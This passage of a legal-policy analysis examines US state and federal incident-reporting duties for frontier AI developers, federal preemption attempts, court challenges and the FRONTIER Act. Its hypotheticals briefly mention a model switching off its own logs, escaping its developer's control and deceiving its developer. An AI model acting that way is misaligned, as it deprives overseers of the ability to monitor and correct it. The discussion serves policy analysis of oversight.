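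California might not accept it either, despite the deadline. The bill covers only models that the Commerce Department designates, using thresholds it would set after the bill became law. A developer whose model had not been designated could claim to meet the federal standard by filing nothing. The bill also requires "expedited reporting" of imminent dangers without specifying a number of hours, while California requires reports within 24 hours. Cal OES could not sensibly apply the test until the Commerce Department had written its regulations.

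The bill's list of reportable events is broad enough to cover the model in the earlier example that switched off its own logs, without anyone having to show that catastrophic risk had risen. It is less clear whether the list covers catastrophes that people cause with a model's help. The bill requires a developer to report that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but does not separately list an attack with a weapon built that way. The duty to send supplemental reports may cover such an attack, and the Commerce Department could add it by regulation, but California's law covers this kind of harm outright.

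Designating a federal rule could also make violations harder to punish. The bill bars state governments from using the information in these reports to regulate a developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the bill's own requirements. If a developer filed a late report, California would say that it was enforcing the federal standard, and the developer would say that California was enforcing California law. Cal OES could still designate such a rule, because the equivalence test concerns only the standards for reporting. New York's office would have the same problem with its copies.

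#### A voluntary CAISI agreement

A developer's agreement with CAISI would not qualify in any of the three states, because a contract between one company and an agency is hard to describe as a law, regulation or guidance document. The agreements also mainly concern model evaluation, not incident reporting. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) described OpenAI's commitment as evaluating models' "national security-related capabilities" and did not mention incident reports. A company could honour such an agreement fully without telling anyone that its model weights had gone missing. CAISI would do better to publish guidance with its own definitions and deadlines, which California and New York could designate.

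#### Whether a developer would declare

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act without its ban on state duties, all three states designate the Act, and a company makes its declaration in each state. At 09:00 on 1 March 2027, the company discovers that an intruder has copied its model weights, and nobody is hurt. It must report to the Commerce Department by 09:00 on 4 March and send DFS a copy. The company sends nothing to Cal OES or the Illinois agency.

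If the company files late, it breaks the law in all three states, although without the declaration none of them would have required it to report this theft. New York might have trouble collecting a fine, because the penalties IRMI lists apply to failing to report an incident "as required by" section 1422, and a developer could argue that only the federal law required this report. Still, by declaring, the company would take on three new legal risks to avoid sending the states a few short reports in the rare cases where somebody is hurt or a model's deception raises catastrophic risk. Its lawyers might well advise it not to declare, and to file the occasional extra report instead.

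### OpenAI's proposal of August 2025

California's clause is much narrower than what OpenAI had asked for. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the legislature was still working on SB 53. He proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

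Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that a state could not match federal bodies in testing that requires sensitive information or national security expertise. He also said that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored the rules.

California's SB 53 accepts federal rules but not European ones, and only for incident reporting. A company using the clause has to meet the federal standard and breaks state law if it doesn't, whereas under OpenAI's proposal it would have complied by signing. OpenAI's letter came only weeks before the final amendments to SB 53, but the timing doesn't show that it prompted the clause. Older reporting laws in other fields already had similar provisions.

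Under California's equivalence test, Cal OES could have designated the EU Code only by overlooking two omissions or by limiting the designation to some incidents. The Code has no counterpart to California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, although its deadlines for stolen weights and for deaths are shorter than California's general deadline of 15 days. It also does not require a report when a model deceives its developer without causing a listed harm or a cybersecurity breach, which can be a reportable incident in California.

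The Substack writer nomadsvagabonds objected at the time, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, that the Code treats public disclosure as optional and that the letter misleadingly equated voluntary work with CAISI with regulatory compliance. Both criticisms of the letter are sound, but they apply much less to the clause that became law, because it does not affect the public documents and a CAISI agreement would not meet its test.

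A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, came closer to OpenAI's version. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would shield a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for catastrophic harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements, or by making an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's similar framework. But it contains no duty to report incidents, so it would not let a developer substitute one government's incident report for another's.

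### What a state loses

California's clause could leave Cal OES with only half of the information it needs. Developers would still have to send it internal-use summaries, but the incident reports that might contradict those summaries would go to the federal government. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, neither office would have both, because the bill requires no regular summaries and the Commerce Department would receive only the incident reports.

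Defenders of the clause can fairly reply that Cal OES doesn't have to designate anything and could hold out until the federal agency promised to share its reports. But a later administration could break that promise, and the clause would not then require Cal OES to revoke the designation, because neither test covers sharing reports with California. Under the FRONTIER Act, California's Attorney General could opt in to receive the reports and pass them on to Cal OES. This arrangement would be more secure than a promise because it would rest on a statute.

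Lehane's argument about expertise is weaker for reporting than for testing. A state may be unable to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but its officials don't need a security clearance to read a short report and compare it with last quarter's summary.

New York's rule resolves most of the objection with very little extra work. The developer follows one federal standard and one deadline, writes one report, and sends it to both the federal government and the state. The extra copy could leak, though New York exempts it from its public-records law. California's exemption covers reports that reach Cal OES under section 22757.13, so a copy that a federal official passed on informally might not be exempt. The California legislature could solve both problems by adding New York's copying requirement to its own clause.

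## Federal attempts to set aside state AI laws

The federal government imposed a reporting requirement on frontier developers before any state did. The requirement lasted about fifteen months, and no comparable federal duty has replaced it. Since then, Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. They helped to defeat one reporting bill, in Utah, but have not removed any reporting duty already in law.

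### The reports under President Biden's order

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

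After a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have told the department about any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to start within six months, so officials could have learned of a model before its training began. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. But the proposal had no deadline for reporting accidents like the states' 72-hour or 15-day deadlines, so a company could have waited until the next round of questions to report a theft.

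President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. Little is publicly known about what companies had sent by then. The Defense Production Act lets companies ask for confidential treatment, and Commerce appears never to have published the number of reports it received.

The states later used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in their own laws. The order's short life also shows a weakness of relying on one national recipient. If the duty to report rests on an executive order, the next president can end it in a day. A future president could try to revive the reports under the same Act, but this would add a federal filing to the state ones, because collecting information for national defence does not by itself stop a state from collecting it too.

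### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have expressly preempted those laws without putting federal rules in their place. Senate budget rules restrict such bills to fiscal matters, so Republican senators rewrote the ban so that states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws only if they wanted federal broadband money.

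Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to object, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed the federal attempts throughout. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, Lennett (2026) attributes the defeat partly to Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. She argued that Congress should not block the states from protecting people until it had passed protections of its own, such as a children's online safety bill.

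California had not yet enacted SB 53, so the ban would have made the law unenforceable from its first day. No federal office would have received the reports instead.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to set aside state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The attorneys general of 36 states and a coalition of about 300 state policymakers wrote to Congress in late November opposing the proposal, and the leaders dropped it in early December. EPIC treats both episodes as evidence that preemption without federal rules is very unpopular. The Senate vote supports this, though a senator who opposed that kind of preemption might still vote for a federal law that required reports and replaced state reporting requirements.

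### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about a week after the defense bill attempt collapsed. The order could not preempt state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A presidential order can override state law only if it uses a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. This order identifies no such power over state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, does not declare any state law void. In it, Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard and, until then, would act against the most "onerous" state laws.

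The order therefore works through instructions to federal officials. Four of them could affect reporting duties.

The order required the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi did so on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). But the task force still has to persuade a judge, and the order gives it no new legal grounds.

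The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list must include laws that may compel AI developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. This part of the order comes closest to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though it does not name them.

Commerce also had to make states with onerous laws ineligible for some of the money in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after building networks. In September 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) put these funds at $21 billion and reported that Commerce's telecommunications agency had not yet specified which states would lose access. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment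 Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that at the end of that month the agency still had not issued the guidance, which was due in March, and that a bipartisan group of senators was pressing for it.

The threat matters much more to some states than to others. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other uses, so it would risk a lot by passing a law like California's. Illinois had planned to spend most of its allocation of more than $1 billion on construction, as *Roth* (2026) reported in Broadband Breakfast in June, so it had less to lose. Any state that lost money could sue on the ground that Congress never attached this condition to the program. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and nobody has yet tested that limit.

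The fourth instruction, which directly concerns reporting, requires the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts when Commerce publishes its list, so a delay at Commerce also delays the FCC. FedScoop reported that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has promised to start the proceeding and said that the commission was "open-minded on where that goes".

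A federal regulation can preempt state law, but only within the authority that Congress has given the agency. The Supreme Court applied this limit to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), when it stopped the commission from overriding state rules on how telephone companies accounted for equipment costs. The FCC has asked about state AI rules in an inquiry into obstacles to building broadband networks. In reply, 23 attorneys general said that their states' AI laws had nothing to do with limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. EPIC (2026) and two other groups also told the FCC that Congress had given it no jurisdiction over the subject. Their argument is stronger than the case for preemption, because a developer reporting a stolen model to Cal OES is not providing a telecommunications service,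 and the report does not slow the building of a network.

State legislatures kept passing AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against, though with narrower laws than they had tried before.

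### The letter to Utah

The administration had more success against Utah's HB 286, which had not yet passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote the bill, which would have covered developers above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations and placed most duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, adding Utah to the states that receive such reports.

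On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The letter was a request from a Republican White House to a Republican legislature and had no legal force. Bills fail for many reasons, so the letter may not have been decisive. Still, this is the clearest case of federal pressure helping to prevent a state from receiving incident reports. Such pressure would presumably work less well on states with Democratic governors, such as California, New York and Illinois.

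Some Republicans continued to support state laws despite the pressure. Lennett reports that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March 2026 to oppose his administration's interference. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and is now a senator-elect.

### The March 2026 framework

Executive Order 14365 also directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress. In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or that cover areas better suited to the federal government. States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

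Whether the framework would end state incident reporting depends on what counts as an undue burden. Requiring a short report after a death seems a light burden, but the administration could argue that catastrophic risk from frontier models is a national security matter and therefore a federal one. The executive order told the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres or state procurement, but it did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk.

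According to Lennett, the framework opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and prefers existing agencies and industry standards. A national reporting office could still be part of an existing department such as Commerce. The framework has no legal effect unless Congress acts on it, which it had not done by early December 2026. Proposals by members of Congress, including the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, differ on how much state law to displace.

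### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI systems that distort their answers. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) reasons that a company deceives its customers if it secretly alters a model's output to serve an ideological aim. If a state law forced a company to do this, it could not obey both that law and Section 5, so Section 5 would override the state law where the two conflicted.

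Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, notes that the FTC does not claim that its Act expressly preempts state law. The case for preemption therefore rests entirely on implied preemption. One weakness in that case is that the statement objects to undisclosed distortion, so a company that told its users how it had changed the model to comply with state law might satisfy both governments, leaving no conflict between them.

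EPIC replied that a company that complies with a state consumer-protection law deceives nobody, and that the FTC cannot use a policy statement to bypass Congress. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, reported that even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted the plan would work.

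Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect incident reporting. A confidential report to Cal OES or DFS doesn't change a model's answers, and the FTC's announcement doesn't mention reporting duties. The statement was still a proposal on 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Challenging a reporting duty in court

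As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. A company or the Justice Department could still sue, and would probably choose among three arguments.

#### Conflict with federal law

The challenger would first need to identify a valid federal statute or regulation that the state duty conflicts with. There is no federal incident-reporting law for frontier AI, and the FTC Act and the communications statutes are poor substitutes. A president's preference for less regulation is not federal law, so it would not be enough for the administration to argue that state reporting frustrates its deliberate choice to end federal reporting when it revoked Biden's order.

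Even an agency with clear authority over a subject doesn't necessarily displace state law by deciding not to regulate. The Coast Guard considered requiring propeller guards on motorboats and decided against it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court still let a man sue an engine maker under state law after his wife was struck by a propeller and died. The case for preempting state AI reporting laws is even weaker, because no agency has a comparable mandate from Congress.

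This argument would become much stronger if Congress passed a reporting statute. For now, the challenger would have a better case by pointing to a specific conflict, such as an incident report that had to include classified information. Such a conflict might excuse a developer from giving the state certain facts, but would leave the rest of the duty in place.

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. A challenger can argue that a state law favours the state's own businesses, controls conduct beyond its borders, or places a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds the local benefits. Lawyers call the last test *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 Supreme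 Court case.

Favouritism towards local developers would be hard to prove, because the state laws treat local and outside developers alike, and several of the largest developers are Californian. Trump's order stresses a different complaint, that states regulate beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states, ruling that a law's practical effects elsewhere were not enough to strike it down.

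But the pork law governed sales within California, and SB 53 has no similar geographic limit on incident reports. A developer that trained a model in Texas, and used it only there, could argue that California had no authority to require a report of an accident. New York's law is less vulnerable to this argument because it covers only models with some connection to the state. In practice, few developers might be in this position, since most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

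Under *Pike*, a challenger would have to show that sending a few short reports seriously burdens interstate commerce, and that this burden clearly outweighs the value to the state of knowing about dangerous failures. Filing similar reports in three states is a nuisance, but it doesn't prevent anyone from selling or using a model across state lines. The argument would be stronger if states imposed requirements that a company could not meet all at once.

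#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment may be the more serious threat, at least to the internal-use summaries. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on a contested subject. California replied that the reports were confidential, but the court found this insufficient.

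An incident report contains mostly facts, but an internal-use summary contains the developer's own judgement of risk, which looks more like the opinions at issue in the *NetChoice* case. California could answer that a model escaping its controls has nothing to do with what the public may read, and that developers need only summarize assessments they have already made. That argument is good but might not persuade every judge. If the challenge succeeded against the summaries alone, California would still learn of accidents but would lose the documents it needs to check whether the developer had foreseen them.

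#### The Colorado case

The main suit so far challenges a discrimination law rather than a reporting law. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a 2024 Colorado act on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care. It made free-speech and Commerce Clause arguments, including that the act would apply to any system that affected a single Colorado resident, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined two weeks later, claiming separately that the act violated equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity. That equal protection claim could not be used to challenge a duty to report stolen model weights.

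In May, before the court had ruled on any of these arguments, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law that starts on 1 January 2027. An agreed court order of 27 April bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes its regulations. The new law could therefore take effect with nobody able to enforce it.

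Under a similar order against SB 53, California could never punish a developer that hid an incident during the protected period, so a challenger could gain something from a suit even if it eventually lost.

### The 2026 security order and the September accord

Neither of the White House's later moves on AI safety appears to require developers to file reports with the federal government. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets a policy of working with companies to secure government and private computer systems. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes 30- and 60-day deadlines in the order for federal agencies to improve their own cyber defences.

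On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that chose to report an accident to the White House under it would still have to send California any report that SB 53 required.

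### The case for one standard, and the replies

Trump's order makes three complaints about state AI laws: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some states regulate beyond their borders. All three rest on the claim that the United States is in a race for AI supremacy and could lose it through cumbersome regulation. When he signed the order, Trump said that a single hostile state could stop a company that needed approvals from 50 states.

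Most of these complaints apply poorly to incident reporting. Only three states have enacted these reporting duties for frontier developers, and their laws share most of their wording. A start-up is unlikely to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and one that did would face no state fine for a missed report until its revenue passed $500 million. The reporting duties don't require a company to change a model's answers or wait for a state to approve a report before continuing its work. The complaint about borders is stronger, for the reason the Texan developer would give.

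The administration could make a better argument by pointing to laws that states may yet pass. If twenty more states passed such laws, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident, a company might spend the first days after an escape working out whom to tell. Utah nearly added another recipient for these reports in 2026. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

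EPIC answers that state lawmakers try out rules that Congress can later learn from. It also thinks the patchwork looks worse than it is, because more than 80 percent of state AI bills fail and most cover only a narrow use. California has some of the most AI laws of any state and is still home to most of the country's AI companies, so the laws have not driven the industry away. But the companies were there long before SB 53 and might stay even if a law slowed them down.

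The argument that states should be free to experiment is weaker for incident reporting than for AI law in general. New York and Illinois copied California's injury condition, so the three states are not testing different definitions of a stolen model. They do differ on deadlines, audits and who receives a report, and Congress could learn from those differences once New York and Illinois have a year or two of filings.

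EPIC's stronger objection is that displacing state laws before Congress has written federal ones would leave nothing in their place. Biden's order no longer requires developers to report to the federal government. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, a developer whose model killed someone today might have to tell the European Union, but no frontier AI law would require it to tell any American office.

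## Bills for one federal reporting office

Much like the failed moratorium of 2025, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from requiring incident reports from AI developers, but it would also create a federal office to receive them. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as a national, risk-based framework. The bill grew out of a much longer draft they released in June. By November, Trahan was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

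### From the developer to the Commerce Department

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to open a confidential channel for developers and the public.

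Suppose that channel is open when the company in the earlier example discovers that its model has escaped. It would have to report the escape within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even though nobody was hurt. The report would cover much the same items as a report to California, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

Large developers would also send internal-use summaries every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. The bill defines "large" differently from the states. A developer qualifies if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spends heavily before it sells much would have to send summaries to Commerce earlier than to California. A developer with no revenue would not have to send summaries, however much it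 spent, but it would still have to report incidents.

The Under Secretary must review everything developers send, so one official would have both the summary that rated an escape unlikely and the later report of the escape. Only staff with a specific need to know may see either document.

The federal recipient could also do more with a report than the state offices can. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new independent assessment of a "very large" developer, one with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government would learn of many events but could act only on large ones. The objection is mostly fair, since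 an escape that endangered thirty people and little property would have to be reported but could not justify an emergency order, because the danger would fall short of a catastrophic risk.

A developer that breaks the reporting rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. Unlike the state fines, this one applies to frontier developers of every size.

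Several details could weaken the system:

- As in California and New York, the 24-hour warning about an imminent danger might replace the ordinary report. The bill sends that warning to a law enforcement agency, and the 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so the most urgent incidents might never reach the new office.
- The bill's express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers independent assessments, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries. Commerce would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. These would probably protect most of a report, but California gives developers a firmer guarantee.
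- The ban on false statements covers only the public transparency reports. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a state attorney general could not prosecute it.
- The bill authorizes no money for the office. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of the register.

### Copies for state attorneys general

State attorneys general can opt in to receive the public's tips as well as developers' reports. Every state is eligible, including those with no frontier AI law, so one filing could be copied to fifty states without extra work for the developer.

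State attorneys general have a right to copies that depends on rules that may never be written. The bill orders the Under Secretary to write rules within 180 days on safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors and what counts as a major change to a model, but says only that the Under Secretary "may" write rules for the opt-in. Because attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" those rules, an Under Secretary who disliked the idea could delay it by doing nothing. An attorney general could ask a court to hold that the right exists without any rules, and might win, but the state would receive no copies during the case. The June draft left less room for delay because it required the Commerce Secretary to issue whatever regulations were necessary to carry out its reporting section.

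The bill also sets no deadline for forwarding a copy of a report, so Commerce could receive one within 72 hours and forward it three months later. By contrast, large developers would have 30 days after receiving their annual compliance audits to send redacted copies to the attorneys general who had opted in.

Cal OES and DFS, the offices that California and New York chose as recipients, would receive nothing directly. In Illinois, the Attorney General could keep receiving incident reports, but the emergency management agency could not. An attorney general could give a copy to the state's AI office, unless the Under Secretary's rules on secure transmission prevented it. The choice of recipient matters most in the first days after an incident, when an emergency agency has more use for a report than an attorney general's office does.

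The bill doesn't protect the copies from state public-records laws either, so California's Attorney General might need a ground outside SB 53 to withhold one.

A state attorney general who has opted in may also sue a developer for the federal fine or for an order to comply. The state must first notify the US Attorney General if it can, and the US Attorney General may join the case. If the federal government sues over the same violation, any state suit must wait and can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits. A lenient federal settlement would therefore probably end the state's case too.

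Only attorneys general who have opted in may sue, so an Under Secretary who never wrote the opt-in rules could keep states from suing as well as from getting copies of the reports. The clause meant to stop states from suing after the federal government has sued also mistakenly refers to the paragraph on state suits instead of the one on federal suits. A court would probably correct the error, but a developer's lawyers could dispute the clause's meaning until then.

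### The ban on state reporting duties

Section 9 bars state and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk.

The bill defines incident reporting as telling any government body about a safety or security incident involving a developer's AI model, or about another event that bears on the model's potential for catastrophic harm. Its examples include stolen weights, loss of control of a deployed model and the failure of a safety measure. A model that a company keeps to itself is not "deployed" under the bill, but the examples are not exhaustive, and the definition is broad enough to cover loss of control of such a model. The ban on state disclosure rules would cover the internal-use summaries.

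The ban covers more developers than the federal duty does. It applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while Commerce would receive reports only on models above 10^26 operations. Section 9 would probably stop a state from requiring developers of smaller protein-design models to report thefts, even though those developers would not have to report to Commerce. The gap would widen each time Commerce raised the computing threshold, and the bill does not let Commerce lower it.

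#### The word "new"

California could argue that SB 53 is not new, because it took effect before Congress acted, and that section 9 therefore stops only later state laws. If a court agreed, developers would have to file with both Commerce and the states. A developer would answer that "new" means additional to what federal law requires, and that a ban on enforcing state laws naturally applies to existing ones.

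The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan supports the developer, because it names the three existing state laws as targets. But a sponsor's summary is not part of the statute, and some judges give such documents no weight. The June draft was clearer because it said states could not "continue in effect" the laws it targeted, but the FRONTIER Act omits those words. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the three statutes in the text.

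The meaning of "substantive" is also open to argument. New York might argue that asking for a copy of a report the developer has already written for Commerce is a procedural requirement, which the ban doesn't cover.

#### Exceptions

States would keep general laws that don't target AI developers. A company that lost its customers' personal data along with its model weights would still have to send any notices that state data-breach laws require. States could also regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors from its harms, and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems.

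A state might use the purchasing exception to recover some of what it lost. California could refuse to buy from any developer that did not agree to send its incident reports to Cal OES. This would bind only companies that wanted to sell to the state, and a developer might object that the contract term was really a regulation.

Section 9 also seems to leave California's protections for employees in place, because it covers what developers report rather than what their staff choose to disclose. It has no effect on the EU AI Office, so a developer that sells in Europe would still have to inform two governments.

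#### The first 180 days and the missing severability clause

Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so the ban would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would then have 180 days to open its reporting channel. If thieves stole a model before the channel opened, there might be no frontier AI law requiring its developer to report the theft to any American office. The gap would last longer if Commerce missed its deadline. Congress could prevent it by delaying the ban until the channel opens.

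The bill also lacks a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. Courts usually try to save the rest anyway. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Congress's silence does not count against saving it.

The states face a risk that the ban could outlast the federal reporting duty. A legal challenge could stop the office from working if a court held that an official with the Under Secretary's powers needed Senate confirmation. That challenge might well fail, but if it succeeded and section 9 survived, developers would report to neither Commerce nor the states. An ordinary severability clause would make this outcome more likely. The states would instead need a provision that ends the ban whenever the federal duty lapses.

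### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a 269-page discussion draft that also covered subjects such as job training, fraud and research funding. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it was split up because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act contains the safety provisions.

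Under the draft, developers would have reported incidents to the director of CAISI, which the draft would have established in law and funded with $100 million a year for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI's model testers would therefore have worked in the same office as the staff who read the incident reports. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so those testers would see a report only if the Under Secretary decided they needed to.

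The draft's reporting duty was weaker. Developers had 15 days from discovery to report an incident, as in California. The draft provided a channel for reports on risks from internal use but set no schedule for them. It also defined incidents differently, leaving out deception and including any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". That might cover every time a user persuaded a chatbot to bypass a safeguard, and an office that received thousands of such reports could easily miss one about a model that had escaped.

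The draft barred state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but preserved those governing models after deployment. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the ban would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state could have argued that an accident with a model already in use has nothing to do with development. The FRONTIER Act avoids that argument by listing incident reporting among the subjects that states may not regulate.

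The draft's reporting duties, its ban on state laws and its section establishing CAISI would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The states could have enforced their own laws again as soon as the federal duty ended. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its federal duty would continue without renewal, but the states could regain their power only if Congress voted to return it.

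### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's US House bill, H.R. 9477, covers incident reports but not frameworks or audits. The Commerce Department would consult developers and other experts before deciding which models to cover. It would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. No state or European law requires legislators to be told that quickly, and the FRONTIER Act would give Congress only an annual report of anonymized figures.

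According to Rep. Moran's office, Commerce could also share the reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement where appropriate. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable clause, so the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an FBI agent had a need to know.

The bill limits how states may use the information in these reports, but that limit does not stop states from requiring their own reports. Under that provision alone, developers would still file with Cal OES, DFS and the two Illinois offices, and would also file with Commerce.

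### The November rewrite

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision replaces the ban in section 9 with "floor preemption" of less protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and make developers disclose, and submit to audits of, any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

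Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A court, the Commerce Department or the state itself might decide, and they would not all reach the same result. The result also depends on whether they compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

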